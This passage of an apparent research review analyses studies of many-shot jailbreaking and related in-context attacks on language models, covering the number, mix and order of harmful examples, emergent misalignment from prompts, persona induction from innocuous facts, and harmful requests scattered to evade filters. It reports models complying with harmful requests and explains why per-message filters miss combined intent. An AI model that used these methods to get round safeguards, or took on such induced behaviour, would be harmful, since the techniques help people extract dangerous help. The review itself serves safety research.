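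Newer models do not always resist better. Gemma-4-31B, which Google released in 2026, was one of the three models in the same study whose compliance rose with the share of harmful examples, along with Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3.1-32B.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* tested models on HarmBench with 0 to 256 demonstrations. Unaltered models gave more harmful answers as the number of demonstrations rose, but harmfulness stayed almost level in two Qwen models from which the experimenters had removed selected weights. This looks like the case where α is zero, although the experiment scored the harmfulness of answers and did not estimate the exponent. The altered models also sometimes produced broken or off-topic text, so part of their apparent safety may come from a loss of ability.

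### The newest models

None of these experiments included GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the developers' own tests are relevant, but they can measure something different. The jailbreak section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two kinds of test, and neither gives results by the number of demonstrations.

One test uses a fixed set of prompts that other AI models wrote to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so the test better measures how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks. The other test uses attackers that read each reply and adapt over several turns. Astra passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A larger n here gives the attacker more chances, whereas in the power law it means more examples in a single prompt.

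OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. This is encouraging, but it may not apply to many-shot prompts, where the attacker writes the assistant's earlier replies and has it comply every time. In a long conversation, the model wrote those replies itself and may have refused several times.

OpenAI ran both tests without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the public product, so the results apply only to the model itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's two latest models share the same underlying model, but Fable, which is available to all users, has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. A many-shot test of the underlying model could therefore overstate how often the attack would succeed against Fable in those two areas.

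## Does it matter what the examples say and where they stand?

Three studies differ on whether the content of the examples matters. Anil and colleagues found that examples on a single unrelated topic failed to jailbreak Claude 2.0, while examples on varied topics worked. Kim and colleagues concluded that prompt length mattered more than the topic or harmfulness of the examples. Dai and Patel found that harmful and harmless examples had clearly different effects on most models, and that the position of the harmful ones also mattered.

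The three experiments had little in common:

| | Anil and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Dai and Patel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 2.0 | Six Llama and Qwen models | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-31B, OLMo-3.1-32B, GPT-OSS-20B |
| What varied | Topic of the examples | Topic, harmfulness and form of the text | Number and position of harmful and harmless examples |
| Final requests | Four categories of misuse | 50 requests that several models refused without examples | 1,404 requests from three benchmarks |
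| Opening instruction | None described | A role that encourages harmful answers | None described |
| Source of harmful answers | A model without harmlessness training | Mostly public datasets | A model altered so that it no longer refuses |
| Judge | Claude 2.0 | GPT-4o | WildGuard, an open safety classifier |

### Topic and variety

Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 for help with deception after showing it examples about deception, examples of discrimination only, or examples from every category except deception. The varied examples worked about as well as the deception examples, but the discrimination examples failed.

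In a wider test, the team left out the matching category for each of the four kinds of misuse in turn. The varied examples usually succeeded less often than matching ones, though success still rose with the number of examples. The separate replication on HarmBench gave a similar result. Examples from the same category as the final request helped, especially when there were few of them, but they were not decisive. HarmBench has too few requests in each category to fill a long prompt, so the team had to repeat some, which makes the benefit of a matching topic hard to separate from any effect of repetition.

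The failure of the narrow examples is less certain because the published results show it for only one pair of categories, and these may differ in more than topic. In the paper's samples, the answer about discrimination is an argument in prose, while the answer about deception is a numbered list of instructions. Claude 2.0 may have had trouble carrying the behaviour over to a different kind of answer as well as a different topic.

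More recent evidence also suggests that varied examples make attacks more effective. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry et al., 2026) tested seven models that accept both images and text. In its text attacks on GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 26.2% when the harmful examples came from one category to 41.9% when they came from eight. The other six models followed the same pattern. But the examples also contained adversarial changes meant to strengthen the attack, so this is not a direct replication of the earlier result.

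Kim and colleagues compared sets of examples on six topics, including crime, privacy and discrimination, with a set of mixed topics. The mixed set was not consistently better, and they concluded that the choice of topic had limited influence.

Their detailed results vary more than that conclusion suggests. With the longest prompts, success against Llama-3.1-70B ranged from 43% to 100% depending on the topic, and the mixed set reached 85%. The study does support the narrower claim that no topic was best across models and prompt lengths.

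Kim and colleagues' result also contradicts that of Anil and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Anil and colleagues controlled whether the examples matched the final request. Kim and colleagues scored every topic on the same 50 requests and did not report separate results for the requests that matched the examples. An average over all 50 could hide a benefit from matching.

### Harmless examples and plain text

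Kim and colleagues then replaced some or all of the harmful examples with ordinary questions and answers. In another test, they filled the prompt with published essays instead of dialogue. All these prompts began with the role instruction. Harmless material often led to at least as many harmful answers as harmful examples did, and the team reports that even meaningless filler could have this effect. They took this as evidence that length matters more than content.

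The appendix allows a closer check. These are the success rates against Llama-3.1-70B at three approximate prompt lengths:

| Content before the final request | 500 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers | 49% | 2% | 85% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 93% | 2% | 68% |
| Harmless questions and answers | 90% | 45% | 33% |
| Essays | 3% | 91% | 15% |

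The content of the examples clearly made a difference for this model, since prompts of the same length had very different results. The figures range from 3% to 93% at 500 tokens, from 2% to 91% at 8,000 and from 15% to 85% at 128,000. No kind of content was the most effective at every length. Kim and colleagues write that harmless examples were consistently more effective than harmful ones against Llama models, but here the harmful examples did much better than the harmless ones in the longest prompts.

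Some of this variation may come from the particular examples used. The team ran each test five times with shuffled examples, yet many of the reported standard deviations are exactly zero, even for prompts with a single example. Runs with different examples would rarely agree so exactly, so the five runs may have reused the same few examples in the shorter prompts. If so, the first column is weak evidence about harmful or harmless examples in general.

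The finding that a prompt can weaken refusal without containing any harmful examples still holds. This matters for safeguards that look for harmful text in a prompt, but it does not show that the examples' content has no effect.

Kim and colleagues also tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. It was more vulnerable to harmful examples than the version trained to follow instructions, but it resisted harmless ones better. Llama's developer, Meta, had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaking, which might explain this difference, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of that training.

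Length can still matter in other ways. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested an instruction meant to make a model resist jailbreaks, adding more and more padding to the prompt. The instruction worked well in short prompts, but in long ones the model did worse with it than without it. This somewhat supports the idea that the role instruction in Kim and colleagues' attacks lost influence as the prompt grew.

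### Three hypotheses about mixed examples

Dai and Patel designed their experiment to find out what a model takes from a prompt that contains both harmful-compliance and benign-compliance demonstrations. The assistant gives a helpful answer in both, so they differ only in whether it should have. Let N_h be the number of harmful examples and N_b the number of benign ones. The paper compares three hypotheses:

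- Under the total-count hypothesis, compliance depends only on N_h + N_b. The model learns that the assistant answers everything, so a recipe for soup counts as much as an answer to a harmful request.
- Under the harmful-count hypothesis, compliance depends only on N_h. The model already answers harmless requests, so seeing more of them tells it nothing new.
- Under the joint-count hypothesis, both numbers matter separately. Benign examples might raise compliance by making the model more cooperative, which the paper calls amplification, or lower it, which the paper calls dilution.

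Every condition produced 2,808 responses, two for each of the 1,404 requests. Dai and Patel presented the examples as earlier turns in a conversation. Unless they were testing order, they put the benign examples first and the harmful ones last.

In Llama, Gemma and OLMo, compliance generally rose with the share of harmful examples when the total number of examples was fixed, and the variation was significant at all six totals tested. Under the total-count hypothesis, compliance should have stayed level.

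The benign examples in this test were general chat requests, which differ from harmful requests in topic and style as well as in harmfulness. Dai and Patel therefore repeated the test with harmless requests that sound unsafe, and again with harmful requests rewritten to be harmless, with a similar length and much the same sentence structure. The trends were the same, so neither length nor distance in topic explains the difference. These three models were responding to whether the assistant had answered a harmful request.

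The paper says that all four models distinguish between the two kinds of example, but the evidence for GPT-OSS-20B is weak. With the rewritten requests, its compliance did not vary significantly with the share of harmful examples, whatever the total number of examples. Examples of either kind barely affected its compliance, so a difference between them is hard to detect.

### Estimating the effect of benign examples

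The next test held the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added benign ones. Dai and Patel fitted a logistic regression to the results:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

P is the probability that the model complies, and P / (1 − P) is the odds of compliance. The odds are 1 when P is 50% and 4 when P is 80%. The regression uses the logarithm of the odds because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, while the right-hand side can take any value. Adding 1 to each example count keeps its logarithm defined when the count is 0.

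The coefficient β₂ distinguishes between the remaining hypotheses. It is zero if benign examples make no difference, as the harmful-count hypothesis predicts, positive under amplification, and negative under dilution.

Because the counts enter as logarithms, each further example has less effect than the one before. Going from no benign examples to 1 doubles N_b + 1, and so does going from 31 to 63, so the regression assigns both steps the same effect. Adding 31 benign examples to a prompt that had none multiplies the odds by 32^β₂. The last column of this table applies that factor to an invented starting rate of 50%:

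| Model | β₂ | p-value | Change in the odds | Compliance, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | below 0.001 | × 0.50 | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | below 0.001 | × 0.54 | 35% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | 0.11 | × 0.96 | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 0.011 | × 1.12 | 53% |

Benign examples made Gemma and Llama substantially less likely to comply. OLMo's coefficient is not significantly different from zero, so its results fit the harmful-count hypothesis. GPT-OSS-20B shows slight amplification, but the regression used about 42,000 responses, enough to make even a very small effect statistically significant. This model complied with 10.3% of the requests when it saw no examples, and from about that rate the same change in the odds would add only one percentage point.

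An earlier version of OLMo did show clear amplification, but it disappeared after a later stage of training, so the effect of benign examples can vary within a model family.

In Llama, diluting the harmful examples with enough benign ones outweighed their effect. The model complied with 33.8% of the requests when given no examples. Compared with that baseline, compliance was 10.5 points lower with 16 harmful and 48 benign examples, 7 points higher with 32 of each, and 17 points higher with 48 harmful and 16 benign.

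These results are evidence against prompt length being the most important factor. Adding benign examples made the prompt longer, yet Llama and Gemma refused more often. The benign examples went at the beginning of the prompt, so they did not push the harmful ones further from the final request. Dai and Patel suggest that benign conversation reinforces the model's role as a helpful and harmless assistant, but they did not test this explanation.

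Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to 38.2% of text requests after four harmful examples spread over a conversation. With eight examples, half of them benign, the rate was 33.6%. But these benign examples may not be comparable to Dai and Patel's, because Zhang and colleagues describe examples that encourage safe behaviour as resembling refusals, and Dai and Patel's benign examples contain no refusals.

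### The order of the examples

To study order, Dai and Patel arranged 32 harmful and 32 benign examples in five ways: with the harmful ones first, in the middle, last, alternating with the benign ones, or at random positions.

Llama, Gemma and OLMo complied most often when the harmful examples came last, less often when the order was alternating or random, and least often when the harmful examples came first or in the middle. Moving the harmful examples from first to last raised compliance by about 35 points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. For GPT-OSS-20B, compliance differed by no more than one or two points across all the orders.

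The assistant complied in every example, so this recency effect depends on whether the most recent requests were harmful, not on how the assistant responded to them.

Placing the harmful examples at the beginning or in the middle gave nearly identical results, although 32 benign examples separated them from the final request in the first case and only 16 in the second. Sixteen benign examples at the end therefore seem to have been enough to produce most of the reduction.

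The pattern was less regular with other mixtures. When a quarter of the examples were harmful, Gemma complied with 51.1% of requests if the harmful examples came last and with 22% to 32% in the other orders. Its rate with no examples was 22.4%, so in some orders 16 harmful examples had almost no effect. When three quarters were harmful, alternating them with benign examples gave a slightly higher rate than putting them last, 72.5% against 68.3%. With that many harmful examples, alternating also leaves harmful ones near the end, so the result is still compatible with a recency effect.

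Llama was an exception when a quarter of the examples were harmful. It complied slightly more often when the harmful examples came first (19.7%) than when they alternated with benign ones (16.7%) or were placed at random (15.8%). All three rates are well below the 33.8% without any examples.

Zhang and colleagues found that success also rose with the number of harmful examples when they spread the examples over several turns. This shows that the attack does not depend on putting all the examples into one message. They concluded that the timing of the examples does not matter, but the experiment did not test the recency effect, because it did not compare harmful examples near the final request with harmful examples far from it.

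Defenders can also use this effect. Chen and colleagues place a single example of refusal at the end of the prompt, after the harmful request, where recency should give it the most influence.

### Copying the format while refusing

A model might treat harmful examples as just another pattern to copy. If so, a model that copies the form of the answers should also copy the assistant's willingness to give them. To test this, Dai and Patel started every example answer with the same words, either a neutral label or a phrase of agreement, and checked whether the model's own answer started that way.

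Llama often copied the format of the examples without complying. Among its refusals, 86.9% began with the neutral label and 51.5% with the phrase of agreement. When only a quarter of the examples were harmful, it used the neutral label in most of its answers but complied less often than it did without examples.

Gemma did almost the opposite, using the phrase of agreement in 52.1% of its compliant answers but only 0.1% of its refusals. OLMo resembled Llama but copied less often, and GPT-OSS-20B generally gave a standard refusal that ignored the format.

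Dai and Patel infer that Gemma's refusal overrides whatever it learned from the examples, while Llama's format is determined separately from whether it complies. The behaviour fits that account, but they did not look inside the models to confirm it. The result also means that a judge that checked only the first words of an answer could count many of Llama's refusals as compliance.

### Why the studies may disagree

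Kim and colleagues and Dai and Patel both tested Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of models cannot fully explain why their results differ. With eight examples, Kim and colleagues recorded a success rate of 0% when the examples were harmful and 22% when they were harmless. In Dai and Patel's experiments, the same model complied more often as the share of harmful examples rose.

The role instruction is an obvious possible explanation, and Kim and colleagues tested part of it. They ran the harmful examples again with an ordinary instruction, and Llama-3.1-8B gave no harmful answers at any length from 1 to 512 examples. Its resistance to harmful examples therefore did not depend on the role. But they did not publish the same test for harmless examples, so we don't know whether those would have had any effect without the role instruction. The instruction may have pushed the model towards harmful answers,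 and the harmless examples may only have made the prompt look less suspicious.

The difference is probably due partly to how the requests were selected. Kim and colleagues kept only requests that several models refused without examples. Dai and Patel kept requests that their models sometimes answered, and Llama answered a third of them before seeing any examples. Benign examples could therefore lower its compliance by making it refuse borderline requests. Kim and colleagues could hardly have observed such a drop, since Llama answered only about 2% of their requests without examples. Dai and Patel could check this explanation by looking only at the requests each model refused at first, but they do not report that comparison.

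The small number of requests is a less convincing reason. With 50 independent requests, the standard error of a success rate is at most about 7 percentage points. That makes small differences unreliable, but it cannot account for a gap between 3% and 90%.

Kim and colleagues propose that their results disagree with those of Anil and colleagues because the examples came from different sources. Kim and colleagues took most of their examples from public datasets, which the models may have seen in training, while Anil and colleagues generated new ones. If an attack depends on unfamiliar harmful text, public examples would be weaker. No one has tested this by comparing familiar and unfamiliar examples on the same model. The HarmBench replication succeeded with public material, but HarmBench appeared after Claude 2.0, so the text could have been new to that model.

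The studies also differ in how they presented the examples and judged the answers. Dai and Patel supplied the examples as earlier turns, whereas Kim and colleagues describe a written dialogue with labelled speakers. Anil and colleagues found that changing the format of the dialogue changed the starting level of their power law but hardly changed the exponent, so presentation could affect success at a given number of examples. One study used WildGuard to classify any answer that was not a refusal as compliance, while the other used GPT-4o to classify each answer as safe or harmful. A vague but harmless reply might therefore count as a success in one study and a failure in the other, and neither team scored its answers with the other's judge.

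## Can examples that look harmless produce harmful answers?

In most of the experiments so far, the final request was openly harmful. But a prompt can also lead to harmful answers when no single part of it looks dangerous. The examples may give subtly bad advice on one subject, and the model then gives bad answers on others. They may be harmless facts that together describe a particular person, whom the model begins to imitate. Or the prompt may split a harmful request into parts that the model has to combine before it can answer or refuse.

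Only the scattered request conceals intent in the strict sense, because it hides a harmful task. With bad advice or an imitated character, the user's final question may be harmless, and the harm first appears in the model's answer.

### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

Researchers first saw bad behaviour spread like this after fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as hostile or reckless ones, to questions unrelated to code. They also tried to produce the effect with examples in the prompt, but could not.

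In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) got misaligned answers from models in four families (Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen) by putting examples from one narrow subject in the prompt and then asking harmless questions about other subjects. With 16 examples, between 1% and 24% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject, and the effect appeared with as few as 2 examples. Larger models were typically more susceptible. Explicit reasoning before the answer did not reliably prevent misalignment.

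Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between staying safe and following the context. Misaligned answers became less common when they instructed models to put safety first, and more common when they instructed models to put the context first. These results fit the explanation but support it only weakly, because any model that follows instructions would probably respond the same way.

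It also leaves open what "following the context" means. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept eight harmful answers fixed and changed only whether the prompt presented them as demonstrations of an assistant's replies or as excerpts from documents for the model to consult. The answers gave reckless advice about either investments or extreme sports. The team then asked 64 other questions, and a judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude nonsense.

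Gemini 3.1 Pro gave almost no misaligned replies after the documents. After the demonstrations, the rate was 30 percentage points higher for investments and 32 points higher for sports. The gap appeared with all ten sets of examples for both subjects, ranging from 11 to 44 points, and persisted on 35 questions unrelated to money, physical danger, medicine or crime. In reply to one question about isolation after a move abroad, the model recommended cutting off the person's social support after the demonstrations, whereas after the documents it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

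Another test used those 35 questions and varied the advice and its presentation separately. When the prompt presented harmful advice as behaviour to continue, 54.3% of replies were misaligned. Safe advice presented in the same way produced no misaligned replies, and harmful advice presented neutrally produced at most 1.4%. Harmful advice was therefore necessary for the effect on this model, but not sufficient. Liu and colleagues concede that this result would also be expected from ordinary instruction-following, since the prompt presents harmful behaviour as something to continue. It is more surprising how far the behaviour spreads beyond the original subject.

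Many current models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5, do not show the effect. Grok 4.1 had gaps of 11 to 13 points, and Kimi K2.5 had a weaker effect that appeared only with examples that stated false beliefs. Afonin and colleagues did find the effect in the Qwen family, so the result may depend on the model version or the prompt.

The number of examples also had a different effect here than in many-shot jailbreaking. With the investment examples, Gemini's gap was largest at two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts as refusals became more common. A long series of reckless answers may help the model recognise that something is wrong, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

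These differences suggest two reasons why Betley and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect in context. They worked mainly with an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also resisted the effect. Their examples were also written in code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the format of the training data strongly affects emergent misalignment from fine-tuning. For instance, rewriting bad medical advice as code made it less effective at causing misalignment. Code may be a poor choice in prompts too, but findings about fine-tuning do not necessarily apply to prompts. In the same study, fine-tuned models misbehaved more on questions that resembled their training data, while models prompted to play an evil persona showed no such trend.

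The apparent author of the examples can also matter. When asked to continue in the same manner, Gemini adopted the harmful behaviour about equally often whether the examples were in tool outputs or in the assistant's earlier messages. Grok did so in 35% of replies when the investment advice came from the assistant, but in fewer than 2% when it came from a tool. Keeping outside material in tool results, as Anthropic advises, therefore helps only if the model treats that material differently.

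### Innocent facts that add up to a character

The forum post *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested examples that contained no bad advice. "Weird generalisation" means broad changes in behaviour after fine-tuning on narrow and often harmless data. The team looked for the same changes without fine-tuning by filling the prompt with questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life. They used facts such as his birthplace and taste in music, not his politics, and no single fact identified him.

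The team then asked five biographical questions to test whether the model identified itself as Hitler, and five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, to test its alignment. A judge model scored alignment from 0 to 100. The team asked each question 20 times for each number of facts.

Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler about half the time after six facts and almost always after 15. The rise followed an S-shaped curve, which the team fitted with a theory of belief updating. According to the post's summary, the model's alignment score fell from about 92 to 53. A score of 20 to 30 with 32 facts is given elsewhere in the post, with no explanation of how the two figures relate. GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler up to about 90% of the time, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80.

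Five questions is a small sample, and asking about ruling the world encourages answers like those a dictator would give. On a broader set of 38 questions, Llama's score fell less, from about 91 to 74.

The method also worked to some extent with the Terminator and with three US presidents. It failed with three other datasets from the earlier fine-tuning research, on German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds, where even 90 examples produced essentially no change. The team suggests that a prompt can only evoke a character the model learned well in training, and that lists of dishes or birds don't identify one. This explanation is plausible, but the team proposed it after seeing which datasets failed.

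A reader who tried to replicate the result found that the model's outputs often included comments on the exercise, such as that someone seemed to be assembling a profile of a person. The team replied that they had seen the same thing and that the effect is "largely role-play". If so, the model often infers what the prompt is asking for, and the facts hide that purpose mainly from other safeguards.

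Three of the team, Kim, Berczi and Ududec, measured this in a larger study of nine personas and thirteen models. Between 3 and 10 facts were enough for a model to adopt the identity more than half the time. Models given harmless characters showed almost no misalignment, while those given harmful ones expressed the character's views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time. Content filters flagged only 3% of the inputs that built up a character from facts, compared with 24% to 33% of equivalent direct instructions.

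A model can adopt a villain's persona from examples and still refuse to help with harmful plans. In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues measured separately how firmly a model held to a persona and how much the persona changed its behaviour. With examples alone, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels, but gave a standard refusal when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists. Versions of the same persona created by fine-tuning or by a direct instruction answered the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly adopted the personas from examples.

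Most of the persona tests used only eight samples per question, so small differences mean little. But the contrast between adopting the name and changing behaviour is clear, and it makes the 80% figure less alarming. That figure is the highest across models and characters, and it counts opinions expressed in character, which may not give anyone practical help in causing harm.

*I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* goes further by using nonsensical questions with yes-or-no style answers, unrelated in meaning to any harmful behaviour. Models could still infer something about an earlier persona from the pattern of answers and act on it when answering safety-related questions. The questions were the same for every persona, so the information must have come from the answers. A filter for dangerous subject matter would find none in such a prompt.

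### Requests the model has to infer

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. In one condition, the request appeared outright somewhere in the prompt. In three others, the model had to infer it from scattered pieces, using a different kind of inference in each. The pieces were not demonstrations, so imitation of an assistant's earlier answers cannot explain the results.

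The team measured a safety ratio, the share of responses that a judge model rated as not completely fulfilling the harmful request. The table averages the three conditions that required inference. The team padded the longer prompts to 64,000 tokens with unrelated text.

| Model | Stated outright, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no added text | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 78% |
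| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100% | 44% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 35% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 27% | 6% |
| Average of all 15 models | 95% | 55% | 42% |

Nearly all the models were much safer when they could read the request than when they had to infer it, even in short prompts. Added text usually made this weakness worse, but Qwen3-Next-80B did better in long prompts. The study predates the newest models, so the table shows a recent weakness but not how common it is now.

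A response counts toward the safety ratio if the model refuses, fails to piece the request together, or gives only partial help. A high ratio may therefore overstate how often a model refuses, and Qwen3-Next-80B's improvement could come from missing pieces of the request scattered through a long text.

Low scores, on the other hand, cannot come from confusion, because a confused model would not fulfil the request. Fu and colleagues also tested harmless requests scattered in the same way. GPT-OSS-20B reconstructed all of them in the hardest condition at 64,000 tokens, while its safety ratio for harmful requests was 40%. It could work out the request but often did not refuse when it was harmful.

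With the longest prompts, GPT-OSS-120B's safety ratio rose from 12% at its low reasoning setting to 40% at medium and 63% at high. This increase is larger than the gap between many of the models in the table, so comparing models without accounting for their reasoning settings could be misleading.

The written reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B gives some idea why. The team sorted its responses to scattered requests in prompts of 16,000 tokens:

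| Reasoning effort | Safe | Harm not recognised | Warned, then complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

In most failures at low effort, the model did not recognize the harm, as we would expect from concealment. At high effort, these failures became much rarer, and in nearly half of the remaining failures the model warned about the harm and then complied anyway. The two problems distinguished in the opening section, hidden intent and weakened refusal, therefore both occur in the same model on the same requests. The exact split is uncertain because the written reasoning may not show everything that affects the answer.

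Afonin and colleagues found no reliable benefit from reasoning when bad advice spreads to a harmless question. This makes sense, because the question contains no harmful request for the model to discover. By contrast, a scattered request has a definite harmful meaning that a model can discover by thinking longer, which is also why some defences train models to state the user's intent before answering.

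Published attacks have also used harmless examples to get a model to reassemble a disguised request.

### Why a filter can miss the combined effect

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) draws a distinction that applies to all of these cases. A conversation contains direct harm if a single message realises a harmful intent by itself. In other conversations, the messages together entail a harmful intent, although no single message does. A filter that examines each message alone can catch only direct harm, however accurate it is.

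For instance, someone could ask the film model whether each character in turn is innocent. Each reply reveals little, but together the replies identify the murderer. Biographical facts combine in the same way. If six unrelated facts are each true of one person in ten, only about one person in a million fits all six. Together, such facts can point clearly to a dictator, even though each would be unremarkable in a quiz.

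Lowering the filter's threshold would not solve this, because the filter would also flag quiz questions and film discussions, which contain the same sentences. A filter also cannot check every combination of messages, since 20 messages have more than a million combinations. It has to interpret the conversation as a whole, which may require a model nearly as capable as the one it protects.

The *AgentHazard* results showed that access to the full text is not enough either. The filters in Kim, Berczi and Ududec's study also judged accumulated context rather than isolated facts. Anthropic reports that its earlier classifiers remained vulnerable to attacks that split harmful information into benign-looking parts.

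In the persona study, a filter might even be right to allow the input, because teachers and writers have good reasons to ask for an imitation of a historical villain. Any harm is mostly in the model's response, so an output filter is more likely to detect it, although Anthropic found that some attacks disguise the output as well.

### When the same words serve good and bad purposes

Even with everything the user wrote, a safeguard sometimes cannot determine what the user wants. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote neutral requests and paired each with a benign and a malicious motive. For example, a request for classic jokes could come from a humorist compiling a book or from someone looking for jokes to use against a group of people. The request is identical in both cases, so analyzing its wording cannot distinguish the two users.

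*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which describes an OpenAI training method, classifies intent as definitely benign, unclear or definitely malicious. Requests with unclear intent are often called dual-use, because the same answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

Models handle such requests inconsistently. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) built 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, and tested 20 models on them. It also reworded each dual-use prompt without changing its meaning. On average, models answered every wording safely in 53% of the sets and every wording unsafely in 21%. In the other 25%, some wordings received safe answers and others unsafe ones. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because many of the models generate different answers to the same prompt and the study does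 not report repeated runs with identical wording.

The team then asked each model how it should respond to the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely. If the model chose an unrestricted answer, it had failed to detect the risk. If it chose a limited answer or a refusal, it could recognise the risk but had not acted on it. Both failures were common, and GPT-5.4's were more often of the second kind. However, the question may have prompted models to look for a risk, so the method probably overestimates how often they had noticed one when they first answered.

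When intent is unclear, leaving out practical details is not enough to make an answer safe, since an explanation of why something works or where it is weak can be useful to an attacker. Uppaal and colleagues found that 58% of high-level answers to dual-use prompts were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. This doesn't show that vagueness makes an answer more dangerous, because models may have given direct answers to easier prompts. When models first turned the request into a safer task and then answered that in detail, only 19% of the answers were unsafe.

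Zheng and colleagues view general answers more favourably, but they measured users' reactions, asking 480 people to rate responses to requests with an assigned motive. General information without actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, and the assigned motive made almost no difference. They conclude that developers should concentrate on writing better refusals instead of detecting intent. But participants liked full compliance best even when their assigned motive was malicious, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to how much a model should reveal.

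## Why do examples change what a model refuses?

Researchers have two main explanations. The first is that examples act as evidence. The model has learned both to comply and to refuse, and each example indicates which the assistant is more likely to do next. The second is that examples act like training data, and reading them changes the model's internal activity much as a short round of fine-tuning would. Both can explain why adding harmful examples usually weakens refusal further, so distinguishing between them requires testing finer details.

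### Examples as evidence

The first explanation comes from research on ordinary tasks. In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior) and revises it as evidence arrives (the posterior). *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) summarises the proposal as matching the examples to a task the model learned in training.

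Suppose the film model's training text contained some assistants who kept endings secret and others who gave them away. A dialogue in which the assistant has already revealed three endings is far more likely to come from the second group, so the best prediction is that the assistant will reveal the fourth.

Wei and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about refusal. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

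P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S

P_H is a distribution that answers harmful requests, P_S is one that responds safely, and λ is the weight on P_H. Safety training makes λ small, but λ is assumed never to reach zero.

Before any examples, the odds of the harmful distribution against the safe one are λ / (1 − λ). By Bayes' rule, an example with request q and answer a multiplies these odds by P_H(a | q) / P_S(a | q), which is how many times more likely the answer is under the harmful distribution. If this ratio is always at least e^Δ for some positive Δ, then k harmful examples multiply the odds by at least e^(kΔ). Because this growth is exponential in k, a few examples can outweigh a very small λ.

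The theorem measures risk as the expected harmfulness of the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. To bring the risk within ε of what the harmful distribution alone would produce, it is enough to have

k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

harmful examples. For safe examples, which bring the risk within ε of the safe distribution, 1 − λ replaces λ.

Take the invented values λ = 0.001, ε = 0.1 and Δ = 2. For harmful examples, the right-hand side is (0.69 + 6.91 + 2.30) / 2 = 4.95, so five are enough. For safe examples it is (0.69 + 0.00 + 2.30) / 2 = 1.50, so two are enough. The next table follows the weight of the harmful distribution when every example multiplies the odds by exactly e²:

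| Harmful examples | Weight of the harmful distribution |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 5 | 96% |

The first two examples barely change the model's likely behaviour, but the next three reverse it. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of λ, reducing λ gives little protection. If training made λ a thousand times smaller, the bound would rise only from five examples to nine. Anil and colleagues' power law led to a similar conclusion about ordinary safety training.

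The contrast between five harmful examples and two safe ones means less than it seems to, because the theorem gives a number that is sufficient but may be more than necessary. With λ = 0.001, the model's risk on a plain request is already within 0.001 of the safe distribution's, so it needs no safe examples to get within 0.1. Wei and colleagues link the contrast to their experiments, in which the defence used fewer examples than the attack.

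A defender is more interested in prompts that already contain harmful examples. If each safe example divides the odds by e², then after ten harmful examples it takes eight safe ones to bring the harmful weight below 10%, and one or two would hardly change it.

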